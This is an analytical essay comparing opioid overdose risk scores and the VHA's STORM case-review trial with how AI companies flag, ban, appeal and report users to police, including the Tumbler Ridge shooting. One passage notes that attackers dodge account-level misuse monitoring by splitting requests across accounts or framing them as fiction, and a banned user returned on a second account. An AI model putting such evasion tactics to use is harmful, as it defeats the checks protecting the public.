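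Other studies are less alarming. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* covers 415,123 periods of stable treatment in patients who showed no sign of misuse. Tapering was associated with a small absolute increase in overdoses and suicides. Abrupt stopping was not associated with a significant difference, which is surprising if sudden changes are the main danger. *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, a study from British Columbia, found more overdoses among patients who stopped opioids, particularly those with a diagnosed addiction, but no increase with tapering. Among people with an addiction who were not taking medication for it, those whose doctors tapered the dose had fewer overdoses. About 70 percent of the Canadian patients had started on doses below the minimum in Agnoli's study, and the researchers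 counted smaller reductions as tapers.

The most favourable result comes from a 2025 study of a single health system, *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*. The patients had only recently begun long-term opioid treatment at higher doses. Those whose doctors began tapering within three months had fewer overdoses over the following year, and the risk of overdose was 60 percent lower when the initial reduction was 20 to 40 percent.

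These findings conflict less than they first appear to. The 2025 study concerned early reductions for patients new to long-term use, while the highest death rates among veterans followed the end of treatment that had lasted more than a year. A pharmacist's sudden refusal to fill someone's usual prescription is much closer to the second case. The *Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (2022), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes equally mixed evidence. In one study, staying off opioids for at least three months roughly halved the risk of overdose. In another, stopping high doses was associated with fewer overdoses but more suicides. The CDC also notes that patients whose doses were tapered were more likely to lose their doctor later, and that doctor may be the person who would have noticed that they were in trouble.

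### What connects a score to an overdose

None of these studies recorded whether a risk score led to the refusal or the smaller dose. To attribute the harm to risk scores, researchers would need to show that high scores make clinicians refuse or reduce opioids, and that patients are worse off as a result.

There is some evidence that clinicians act on NarxCare. Kathryn's gynaecologist cited it in writing, and the CDC has acknowledged that practices have dismissed patients because of information from prescription databases. NarxCare's maker presented data from six states at a webinar that WIRED reported on. Opioid prescribing in those states was already falling before the software arrived, and the decline then sped up by about 10 percent. That suggests the software affected prescribing, but the states may have tightened their rules at the same time, and patients may have been better off without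 some of the missing prescriptions. The company also says that buprenorphine prescriptions have risen in areas that use NarxCare, which would be a benefit.

When someone at the webinar asked whether the company was measuring effects on patients' lives, its data science manager said it was looking for the data to do so. Buonora and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no published study had yet linked Narx Scores to outcomes such as overdoses or hospital stays.

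Earlier research by Kilby, the economist who imitated the Overdose Risk Score, came closer to testing the whole sequence, though it studied prescription databases rather than scores. Thirty-eight states introduced these databases at different times between 2004 and 2014, so Kilby could compare places that already had one with places that did not. Where the databases reduced prescribing, medical spending rose, hospital patients reported more pain and people missed more days of work, which was the opposite of what Kilby had expected. But few clinicians would have seen a score during most of those years, because the company behind NarxCare only bought the original scoring program in 2014.

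Researchers could test directly whether NarxCare's default flags harm patients by comparing people just above and just below a flag's cutoff. These flags appear when a patient exceeds a fixed number, such as five prescribers in a year. Patients with six prescribers are probably much like those with five, but only those with six are flagged. If the flagged patients lost their prescriptions more often and were then hospitalized more often than the small difference between the groups would predict, the flag would be the likely cause. Until someone runs this test, it is reasonable to think that scores harm some patients, but nobody can say how many.

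### What people lose with an AI account

No one has studied banned AI users the way Lagisetty and colleagues studied patients looking for a doctor. Most of what is known comes from news reports and users' own posts. The users who post are probably angrier and more certain of their innocence than the average banned user.

The largest losses in these cases involve work. On April 17, 2026, Anthropic suspended every Claude account at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), about 60 employees lost access for 15 hours, and the email they got did not explain which rule anyone had broken. NDTV reports that Patricio Molina, a Belo executive, wrote that they had lost their conversation histories and the tool's connections to their other software. Anthropic restored the accounts after Molina complained publicly,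 and the only explanation was that the suspension had been a false positive. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the publicity led it to restore the accounts.

An employee of an agricultural technology company described a similar morning in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a forum post by alpinisme. The employee says about 70 colleagues woke up to suspension emails. Each email was addressed to one person, so the employee first assumed the ban was individual and began reviewing their own recent activity for a cause. More than a day later, the company was still waiting for an answer. A Reddit post quoted by the blog Raw Signal seems to describe the same event, but puts the number of users at about 110. It also says the company's administrators could not check usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses too.

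When an AI company bans a developer, the ban can also harm people who have never had an account with the company. In *Account Deactivated in Error*, Balakhonov, a UK developer who was spending $100 to $300 a month on OpenAI's API, says the ban hurt both his business and its users. Losing a homework app is a nuisance, but some businesses build tools for patients or emergency services, and the people who depend on those tools may have no warning that an AI company has doubts about the developer.

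Banned users can lose money they have already paid. *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* (2026) is a post by a developer in Kazakhstan who had unused API credits and a current ChatGPT subscription when OpenAI closed the account on March 30. OpenAI passed the refund request to a billing specialist, and the post doesn't include the outcome. OpenAI's terms, as ConductAtlas (2026) quotes them, make payments non-refundable except where the law requires otherwise. The sums are usually modest. The researcher OpenAI banned for analysing a television had about $500 in credit, more than most of the users in these accounts mention.

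Saved conversations can be harder to replace. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, though it may restrict what they can see depending on the violation. OpenAI's ordinary export works only for logged-in users, according to VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026). OpenAI also accepts data requests through a privacy portal, but it does not explain on its help page whether this works for closed accounts. During a wave of complaints in November 2026, some users wrote that they had lost notes and diaries kept in ChatGPT when they lost their accounts.

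Someone who keeps a diary in a chatbot may also use it for company or emotional support. A ban would take away both the chatbot and the record of what the person had confided to it, without the handover a therapist would normally arrange. The danger is probably greatest when the flagged messages were about violence or despair, because the person may be in distress. This is an inference, because the diary complaints are users' own accounts of losing files, and there seems to be no study of how people who relied on a chatbot for support fare after a ban.

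Banned AI users are better off than flagged patients in one respect. They can usually open an account with a competitor the same day, whereas Ward faced the same score at every pharmacy he tried. Within one company, a ban on one account can lead to the closure of others. VPNLab.io mentions a subscriber who said that OpenAI had closed their account over an alleged link to a previously banned one, although they had no other accounts. Switching to a competitor also won't help in the few cases that a company reports to the police.

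### How Google locked a developer out by mistake

A ban can do more damage when the AI company also runs the person's email. On November 28, 2026, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. According to Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, Noah had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, and Google disabled his account while he was completing the identity check the tool required. The notice said the account appeared to have been used together with others to break Google's rules and might have been created by a bot, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*. If he did not resolve the suspension, Google would consider deleting the account from October 2027.

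Millions of people saw the post, and many developers concluded that they could lose their email, photos and files by using Google's AI. They had some reason to worry about Antigravity. In a thread on Google's own forum, *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, vrbarros reported losing access to the tool after a few hours and guessed that the cause was a browser extension that tracked usage limits. A reply mentioned a "system-wide automated unban" for people suspended in the previous week. In *Antigravity AI Ultra ($250/mo) Account Locked*, another user guessed that they were suspended because an old folder's name referred to a forbidden type of tool.

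Google restored Noah's account within a day and said that the suspension was a mistake that "has nothing to do with AI usage". Its automated systems had been looking for signs that someone had hijacked the account. IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, confirmed this. Noah agreed, and thought he had triggered the suspension by activating a trial on an account that had been inactive for some time.

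The case shows how much one flag can affect when many services share an account, but it is not an example of a misuse monitor misjudging a user. In a second complaint that spread the same weekend, the developer Ed Andersen said that trying to pay for fried chicken with his phone had led Google to freeze his payments account. The freeze stopped his advertising income and then led to his YouTube channel being suspended from the programme that pays its creators. Andersen did not say that he had lost his whole Google account, and his story did not involve AI.

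Google responded quickly by expanding text-message verification, so that more people could unlock their accounts themselves, and by changing Antigravity's terms on December 1. According to *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026), users who break the tool's rules can now lose access to Antigravity, with a way to appeal, but not to the rest of their Google account. The earlier terms had put users' "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts" at risk, which left some people unsure how far a suspension would extend.

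This promise would not have helped Noah, because he was not suspended under Antigravity's rules. Google's anti-hijacking systems can still lock someone out of their entire Google account by mistake. A full lockout may be the right response when a thief really has taken over an account, because the thief could use the email to reset the owner's other passwords. It is harder to see why anyone should lose their family photos over a bad request to a coding tool, and Google's new terms reflect that.

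The episode also shows that mistaken bans sometimes have consequences for AI companies. A company that wrongly bans a subscriber normally loses only a small monthly fee. The consequences were greater in this case because millions of people saw Noah's post, Elon Musk joined the argument, and a Google DeepMind employee personally promised to fix the problem. Most people who lose an account can't reach an audience that large.

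### What people do to avoid a ban

Several developers responded to Noah's case by promising to keep Google's AI away from their main accounts. The programmer Steve Yegge said it would be months before he considered using a Google model again. Nobody has measured whether these developers followed through. Some developers also recommended opening a spare Google account just for trying new models. That might protect their email, but Google had cited the use of several accounts as a sign of abuse in its notice to Noah, so opening one could itself get someone flagged.

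Other people may keep using the same model but ask it fewer questions. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article claimed to be "very careful" with an employer's chatbots, because nobody can know where the conversations will end up or how they might affect later use. A security student who has heard about bans might avoid asking how an attack works, even though the company would have allowed the question. Evidence of such self-censorship is only anecdotal so far. AI companies could look for it by checking whether harmless questions about security or biology become rarer after a widely reported wave of bans, especially among users who were never flagged.

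Some users advise switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, so there is no account for a company to close. After the Belo suspension, some commenters recommended this to Molina, while others suggested paying for two AI services in case one cut them off. Tom's Hardware notes that running a model privately takes equipment and effort, and that Claude was still well ahead at programming. Hugging Face moved to an open model because requests were blocked, not because it was banned. It is not known how many banned users have switched.

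If many flagged users leave, the company's monitoring will cover fewer people. An attacker who leaves can carry on unwatched, while a harmless developer loses some convenience and perhaps some quality. Doctors have a similar worry about patients whose prescriptions they stop. Bev Schechtman, who helps run a patient advocacy group, told KFF Health News that some patients had turned to illegal suppliers after losing their prescriptions, so doctors couldn't monitor what they were taking and no database recorded it.

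## What flagging prevents and how far the opioid comparison holds

Clinicians and AI companies have to weigh these harms against the harms of failing to notice a dangerous person. According to McElfresh and colleagues, 106,699 people in the United States died of a drug overdose in 2021, and most of those deaths involved an opioid.

People also judge each other without scores. The Michigan clinics that turned away a caller's mother knew only that she took opioids. A score at least applies the same rules to everyone, and researchers can test it for errors more easily than they can test a receptionist's hunch. Scores also help specialists choose which patients' records to study, since no team has time to study them all.

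For AI companies, the alternative to judging individual accounts is often to be stricter with everyone. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked for all users. With a reliable account-level score, a company could restrict a few accounts and leave students and doctors alone. That only works if the people who act on the score respond sensibly. The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, has tested one response in a large randomised trial.

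### How STORM ranks patients

The VHA introduced its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation, or STORM, in 2017. Every night, it uses medical records to estimate each patient's risk of an overdose or a suicide-related event within a year. *Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022), a profile by AHRQ, a US government health research agency, lists some of the inputs, including mental illness, addiction, sedative prescriptions, emergency visits and earlier overdoses or suicide attempts. NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score leaves out mental illness and earlier overdoses.

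Clinicians see the estimate as a percentage and as one of four categories, from "low" to "very high". The dashboard also shows the reasons for the estimate and lists suggested responses, such as supplying naloxone, writing a suicide safety plan, treating addiction with medication or trying other pain treatments.

Most of STORM's flags are wrong, as with the other opioid models. When the developers tested it on old records, the 100,000 patients with the highest scores (8.8 percent of the total) included 50.2 percent of those who had an overdose or suicide event. AHRQ adds that STORM would incorrectly identify "only 7.9%" of that high-risk group. This figure is almost certainly the false positive rate, the share of all patients without an event whom STORM would flag, because the literal reading would mean that 92 percent of the flags were right and that about one patient in six had an event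 in a year. With a false positive rate of 7.9 percent, about 2 percent of patients had an event, and the PPV was about 12 percent.

In March 2018, the VHA ordered its medical centres to set up teams to review every patient in the "very high" category. Each team includes someone from the addiction programme or a mental health clinician, and can add specialists in pain, pharmacy or primary care. The team reviews the patient's risks, prescriptions and existing safeguards, then changes the treatment or sends recommendations to the patient's doctors. It can recommend a lower dose, but a flag does not automatically reduce or end any treatment.

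### The randomised rollout

At first, "very high" meant the top 1 percent of patients, whose predicted risk was above 16.56 percent. The VHA then extended the category to the top 5 percent, those above 6.09 percent. It randomly assigned its 140 medical centres to make the change in either February or August 2019. This let researchers study the 44,042 patients between the two thresholds by comparing those whose centres already had to review them with those whose centres did not yet.

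| Within 127 days | Review not required | Review required |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 32,197 | 11,845 |
| Had a recorded case review | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| Had a recorded overdose, suicide-related event, fall or other serious event | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Died | 6.7% | 6.9% |

The raw death rates were almost the same with and without required review. After adjustment for the month, the medical centre and the patients' characteristics, the odds of death were 22 percent lower where review was required (95 percent confidence interval, 6 to 35 percent lower). This kind of trial needs an adjustment for time because the patients who had to be reviewed mostly entered later, when other things may also have changed. But the benefit appears only in the statistical model.

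Another reason for caution is that the researchers found no significant change in serious events such as overdoses and falls, which the trial was designed to measure. They added deaths as an exploratory outcome after the trial had begun, which makes that result more likely to be due to chance. They explain the mismatch by suggesting that patients who get more attention also have more of their overdoses and falls recorded, which could hide a real improvement, whereas the VHA learns of nearly all deaths. The trial also provides no evidence about the top 1 percent of patients, because their centres had to review them throughout.

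### Whether the score or the care did the work

Every patient in the trial had a STORM score, including those whose centres did not have to review them. The trial therefore tested what clinicians did about a high score, and cannot show how much the score itself contributed. To find that out, researchers would have to give the same review to patients chosen in some other way, such as by dose, and compare the deaths. STORM probably helped to choose the right people, since AHRQ reports that it identified nearly twice as many future overdose and suicide cases as earlier methods.

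The reviews may not explain the whole result either. The requirement led to about 26 extra reviews for every 100 patients. To lower the odds of death by 22 percent across the whole group, those reviews alone would have had to cut the death rate among the extra patients reviewed from about 7 percent to about 1 percent. That is hard to believe, unless the teams picked out the patients in the most danger. Doctors may also have taken more care with anyone newly labelled "very high" risk, with or without a formal review. Or the true benefit may be near the low end of the interval, where the reviews would have had to prevent only about one in five deaths among the extra patients reviewed.

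By STORM's estimates, more than 83 percent of the patients in the trial would not have an overdose or suicide event in the following year. If their doctors had refused them opioids, most of the refusals would have been mistakes. A review by several specialists does little harm to someone who was never going to overdose, and it may help a patient whose doctors have not been talking to each other.

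Li, Barr and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality*, looked separately at the 10,685 trial patients on long-term opioid treatment. Where review was required, the share who stopped opioids was 11 percentage points lower, and the share who died was 3.3 points lower (interval 1.0 to 5.6). Requiring review apparently made these high-risk patients more likely to keep their medication, whereas some clinicians have responded to patients' high NarxCare scores by refusing them opioids.

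Patients who kept their medication may have survived for other reasons. Stanford Health Policy's *What Happens When Patients Lose Their Long-Term Opioid Treatment?* describes a study of people who suddenly lost their opioid prescriptions because their prescriber left the workforce. They had more mental health crises for several months, but no significant increase in overdoses or deaths.

The same policy may have harmed a different group of veterans. Auty, Barr, Frakt and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients*, examined 28,251 patients who received a new diagnosis of opioid addiction during the trial. At centres that had to review the top 5 percent, the odds of death within 90 days of the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high as elsewhere (interval 1.06 to 2.87). Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but none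 afterwards, the odds were 5.87 times as high (interval 1.85 to 18.58). This second figure is shaky because the interval is wide and because people who die soon after a diagnosis cannot fill another prescription, so early deaths helped to determine who was in the group.

Rastegar, in *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids*, suggests that doctors may have cut off opioids too quickly, or that clinics had too little support to offer people with a new diagnosis. Auty and colleagues sorted patients by medical centre, which means many may never have been reviewed. The wider category strained the clinics' staff, so some patients may also have received less care while specialists were busy reviewing others. An AI company whose investigators spend their time on false alarms has a similar problem.

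Not every clinic can afford a team of specialists for each flagged patient. In *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, Gellad, Chen and colleagues (2026) plan a randomised trial in primary care that combines a predicted overdose risk with prompts in the patient's electronic record. The trial should show whether this much cheaper response is enough.

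### Misuse that AI companies report stopping

AI companies have published nothing comparable to the STORM trial. Their evidence consists mostly of examples and totals. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), some of the users had posed as a dating agency, law firms or US officials.

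Some of these cases support the argument for looking at whole accounts. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) mentions a small set of accounts, probably based in China, whose users asked about US persons, online forums and the locations of federal buildings, and wanted advice on face-swapping software. A tourist might ask where a federal building is, and a film student might ask about face-swapping, but the requests are much more suspicious together.

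In another case, ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. A check that looked only at individual requests would have ended there. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the same person had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations. From this, OpenAI concluded that the effort was "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

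Companies choose which successes to publicise, and it is hard to tell how much harm the bans prevented. The people behind the banned accounts used ChatGPT alongside other tools, including social media accounts that OpenAI cannot close. A romance scammer who loses access to ChatGPT can still write messages with another model or by hand.

Total ban counts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year but does not break the number down by reason, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the accounts belonged to attackers.

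The clearest evidence of correct flags concerns images of child sexual abuse. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects them. About 84 percent came from hash matching, which detects copies of known files. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the same period, according to its *Trust & transparency*. A match with a known file leaves little room for misunderstanding, and companies can find one without scoring the whole account. These reports are good evidence for monitoring, but they give little support for judging a person's intentions from months of conversation.

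### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and finally herself. The Standard reports that 27 people were injured.

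OpenAI had flagged her account eight months earlier, in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who considered both a ban and a report to the police. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by Fortune (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

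She used ChatGPT after the ban through a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but discovered the account only after her name became public.

Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI. They allege that its investigators judged her a credible threat and wanted to tell the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations did not influence it.

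Whichever version is right, OpenAI's software flagged a future killer among hundreds of millions of users, and people then read what she had written. Stricter monitoring would not have changed the outcome unless OpenAI had also responded differently to the flag. It might have caught her second account, but that would probably have led to another ban.

### When an AI company should call the police

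OpenAI seems to have loosened its reporting rules before the attack. Sixteen days after it, O'Leary wrote that the company had begun working with mental health and police experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, and that it would report the account if it discovered it today. If the new criteria were already in use before February, rechecking accounts banned under the old ones might have led OpenAI to her. O'Leary did not mention doing this.

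She did promise direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds for flagging violence. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

OpenAI published its current approach on April 28. Staff investigate potentially serious cases using structured criteria, and consult mental health and behavioural experts about difficult ones. The company notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not discussed a target, a weapon or a time. It is unclear what "imminent" means here, since OpenAI says the new criteria would cover a flag that came eight months before the attack.

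*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in California in September, arguing that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting. A call might have prevented it, but nobody knows what the police would have found in June 2025 or what they could lawfully have done.

Hindsight also makes it easy to overlook the other people whom OpenAI flagged for writing about violence and who never hurt anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers examine 10,000 such accounts, ten of which belong to future attackers. Under a strict rule they report three of the attackers and 30 harmless people, and under a looser one they report eight attackers and 400 harmless people. With the looser rule, the police learn of five more attackers but also investigate 370 more harmless people, or 74 for each additional attacker. Any company that lowers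 its threshold faces this kind of trade-off.

Many people would accept 74 polite police visits to prevent one school shooting, but they might feel differently about 74 armed raids, some on people in a mental health crisis. A company can restore a banned account, but it cannot undo a report once officers arrive, and it does not control how they behave. Some of the people reported would be novelists, or teenagers saying things they don't mean. If people with violent thoughts learn that a chatbot may report them, some will stop confiding in it and no longer see its suggestions to seek help.

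In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) accepts that a report would have been better than a ban in this case, but opposes a lower reporting threshold. Geist argues that the same standard would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, and so to almost everything people write. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects that compulsory reporting is a last resort, used only once harm is imminent, and would do nothing to make chatbots safer before then.

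Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, disagrees. He told Bond that the shooting showed the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A requirement would at least remove the commercial temptation to stay silent. But if the law punished companies only for failing to report, they would have the same incentive as a doctor who fears prosecution, and would report people whenever in doubt.

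Canada has so far moved closer to Geist's position. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, which ministers put before Parliament in June 2026, covers chatbots as well as social media. According to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*, companies would have to be transparent about their thresholds for reporting a crisis. Publishing a threshold would let people debate it before the next attack, but attackers could also use it to learn what to leave out of their conversations with a chatbot.

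AI companies have options between a ban and a call to the police. OpenAI can alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it detects possible signs of acute distress. In April, it was also preparing to let adults name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user might need support. As with STORM's case reviews, a mistaken flag may then do the person little harm. Such measures would be useless against a fraud gang, and dangerous if the trusted contact were the intended victim.

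### Where AI users differ from opioid patients

An opioid score is mainly supposed to protect the patient it flags. A doctor who withholds a drug for this reason overrides the patient's wishes for their own good, and can at least discuss the risk with them first. An attacker who uses AI endangers strangers, who never agreed to the risk. That gives AI companies a stronger reason to step in, even against the user's wishes. It also means they can seldom copy the VHA's case reviews, because most veterans would welcome help with their pain, but an attacker would not want to be reviewed.

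Mistakenly refusing a patient opioids usually does more harm than mistakenly refusing an AI user. Losing access to a chatbot doesn't cause withdrawal or leave anyone in severe pain, so an AI company can reasonably tolerate more false positives than a pharmacist, at least when the result is a delay or a weaker model. This argument is less convincing when someone's livelihood depends on the account, and it doesn't hold at all if the company calls the police.

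This difference is even larger because a banned user can usually switch to a competitor, while a patient may have nowhere else to go. But these alternatives also make a correct ban less effective, since an attacker can switch companies too or, as Van Rootselaar did, use a second account. Cutting off a patient can also leave the danger in place, because patients who turn to illegal suppliers often get something far more dangerous than the drug their doctors refused them.

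Clinicians also have a duty of care, and a licensing board can discipline them for abandoning a patient. An AI company's relationship with its users is mostly commercial. The company does not normally owe them continued access, so it has more freedom to cut off a user when it is unsure. But the duty of care also gives patients some protection against mistakes, and AI users have less of that protection. A doctor can examine a patient and ask why the record lists six prescribers, while OpenAI's reviewers work mainly from what the user typed.

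An attacker can try to avoid being flagged by spreading requests over several accounts or presenting them as fiction, whereas a patient cannot edit what a pharmacist has reported to the state. A test on last year's attackers will therefore probably overstate how many the system catches now. If attackers learn to avoid the signals while harmless users carry on as before, a growing share of the flags will fall on harmless people. Opioid scores should lose accuracy more slowly, although a frightened patient may also change their behaviour by avoiding a second doctor.

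Outcomes are much easier to observe in medicine. The VHA could count deaths under two different policies and find that one policy might have helped one group of patients and harmed another. An AI company rarely learns what a banned user did next. Its claims about how much harm it prevents therefore deserve less confidence than the VHA's, and so do its critics' claims about how many banned users are innocent. Companies could run randomised tests of milder measures, such as delays or an extra human review. They could not responsibly run such tests on users suspected of planning mass murder, because that would mean taking no action against some of them.

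The worst case is also far deadlier for AI, since an overdose usually kills one person and a successful biological attack could kill thousands or more. That can justify investigating people on evidence that would be too weak for an overdose risk, even though nearly all of them will turn out to be harmless. It does not justify banning them all if a closer look would clear most of them within minutes. The argument also applies only to the few subjects where a catastrophe is possible. The risk of a pandemic is a reason to examine requests about viruses closely, but not to suspend someone for analysing their own television.

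## Notice, explanation and appeal

A person who is wrongly flagged has to find out about the flag, learn the reason for it, correct any errors in the record, persuade someone to review the decision, and recover what they lost. Patients can often see the data behind an opioid risk score, but nobody they complain to can make a clinician treat them. AI users can usually appeal, but they seldom learn exactly what they are appealing against.

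### Finding out about a flag

Patients usually learn about a high score from the clinician who acts on it, if they learn about it at all. Kathryn, the Michigan student with two sick dogs, found out because a hospital employee mentioned her scores and her gynaecologist's office named NarxCare in a letter. If a doctor says only that opioids are not appropriate, the patient has no reason to suspect that software played a part.

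Users are unlikely to miss a ban, but milder restrictions are easier to overlook. OpenAI shows a message when it runs extra checks, and Anthropic labels answers that come from a weaker model. But OpenAI switched some GPT-5.3-Codex users to an older model before it had built a way to notify them. Users who aren't told may blame any drop in quality on the model or their own instructions, and not think to appeal.

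Warnings give users a chance to object before they lose anything. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings that the account could be closed. Users can appeal these warnings as well as bans. Appealing a warning may be worthwhile even if the warning has no immediate effect, because repeated violations can lead to a ban.

### Learning the reason

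A patient who knows about their Narx Score can often work out roughly why it is high. Bamboo Health publishes the inputs and their approximate weights, and the patient can get their prescription data from the state and count the prescribers and pharmacies. They can't reproduce the exact score from their own data, because it depends on how they compare with everyone else in the state's database.

In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI writes that it "may notify you with details and reasons", but does not commit to doing so. Its *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists general causes, from harmful content to "excessive or abnormal usage patterns", and recommends "clear and policy-compliant prompts", which is little help to users who believe their prompts already complied.

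In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, the developer sergeykomlev describes using Codex to build a feature that let users and administrators of the developer's own service export account records. About a day later, OpenAI sent a "Cyber Abuse" warning. The developer appealed and explained the project, but OpenAI upheld the warning without saying which request had caused it, which part of the policy applied or what to avoid in future. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify this account, but it is plausible because code that exports many users' records looks much the same whether an administrator or a thief runs it.

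Some banned users report getting even less. In *Account Deactivated*, another thread on the forum, a support representative wrote that OpenAI could neither restore the account nor "provide any additional information regarding the enforcement decision". The user had asked how to disprove an accusation they didn't understand.

### Correcting the record

Bamboo Health tells patients to report errors in the data to the state, and to take complaints about a refusal to the clinician, the state's database administrator or the medical board. Each of these parties can solve only part of the problem.

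| Whom to ask | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| State database administrator | Supply the patient's prescription data and correct an entry | Decide whether the patient gets the drug |
| Clinician | Reconsider a refusal, or ask the state for a correction | Change the state's record directly |
| State medical board | Consider a complaint about the clinician | Write the prescription |
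| Bamboo Health | Explain in general how the scores work | Correct the state's data or overrule the clinician |

The pharmacy is not on Bamboo Health's list, but it reported the prescription, so it may be the quickest source of proof that an entry is wrong.

Correcting an entry may not lower the score by much. The invented patient in Bamboo Health's manual, described earlier, had a narcotic score of 632. Suppose a pharmacy had recorded the wrong prescriber, and the correction removed all the overlapping prescriptions but left the patient's other ranks unchanged. The weighted total would fall from 504 to 390, and the score to about 490. A clinician would still see a high score, since most patients score below 200.

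In other cases, the record is accurate, so there is nothing to correct. Vets did prescribe controlled drugs for Kathryn's dogs, and pharmacies recorded them under her name. A cancer patient with six prescribers has an accurate record too. These patients need clinicians to interpret their records differently, but a database administrator can't make a clinician do that.

Even a much lower score would not oblige a clinician to take a patient back. Bamboo Health stresses that the clinician makes the decision. That is a reasonable rule for medical judgement, but it also lets the company send complaints about a refusal back to the clinician, who may have refused because of the company's score. A clinician who ended the relationship may not want to resume it, and the next one may be just as afraid to prescribe.

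AI users generally can't see the record they need to correct, so they have to guess what would clear them. OpenAI asks people who appeal for their account details, any relevant context, the steps they have taken to fix the problem, the dates of any suspected break-in and any card charges they don't recognise. Those questions suit someone whose account was hacked, but a person whose intentions OpenAI has misjudged has to explain months of conversations without knowing which of them matter.

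Google's appeal form for its coding tool Antigravity apparently left users even less room to explain. *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, a post on Google's forum, complains that the form had only a checkbox and nowhere to add context. The user posted evidence that two forbidden tools, OpenCode and OpenClaw, were not on their computer. But the user also mentioned using Claude Code, and Google had forbidden using any of the three with an Antigravity login, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Using Claude Code separately doesn't break that rule, though it might explain the flag. If Google had named the tool it suspected, the user could have answered the right accusation. Google later restored access without giving a reason.

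### Getting a person to look again

In the EU report for 2024, OpenAI stated that a "human agent" reviews appeals against closed accounts. But in *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, Vetalsmirnov, a developer who ran a small bot that wrote video scripts, says OpenAI rejected their appeal within seconds. If so, a person probably did not read it. OpenAI may have changed its procedure since 2024, or the quick reply may have been an automatic message about a decision that a person had made earlier. A company representative added a note to the private support case, and the outcome is unknown.

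A user in the thread *Account Deactivated* quotes a July 2026 letter in which OpenAI upheld its decision "to issue a warning" and refused to consider further appeals. OpenAI had in fact closed the account. If the quotation is accurate, the company either sent the wrong template or reviewed the wrong decision, and the user had no way to point this out.

Users banned by Anthropic have to log in to reach the appeal form, and the company warns that replies are taking longer than usual. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news report, collects complaints about the appeal process. One developer said Anthropic disabled their paid account on October 3, rejected their appeal with only a general reference to its usage policy, and told them the decision was final when they tried again. Others said that nobody answered their forms, or that the appeal page had no form. These complaints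 are unverified, and users who got a quick and fair answer had less reason to post.

OpenAI reported for 2024 that the violations leading to a ban typically came from manual review, so an appeal may be the second time a person has read the same messages. Whoever reviews the appeal is unlikely to reach a different conclusion without new information, such as a work contract or the rest of the project. OpenAI says it may consider additional information, but it also says that misusing the complaints process "may also result in action", which could deter an honest user from trying again with better evidence.

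Outside reviewers also need the evidence, since they have little to review without the messages. The Appeals Centre, a European body that settles disputes between users and online platforms, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the "vast majority" of cases about suspended accounts, platforms can't or won't supply the content it needs to judge the decision.

### Anthropic's appeal figures

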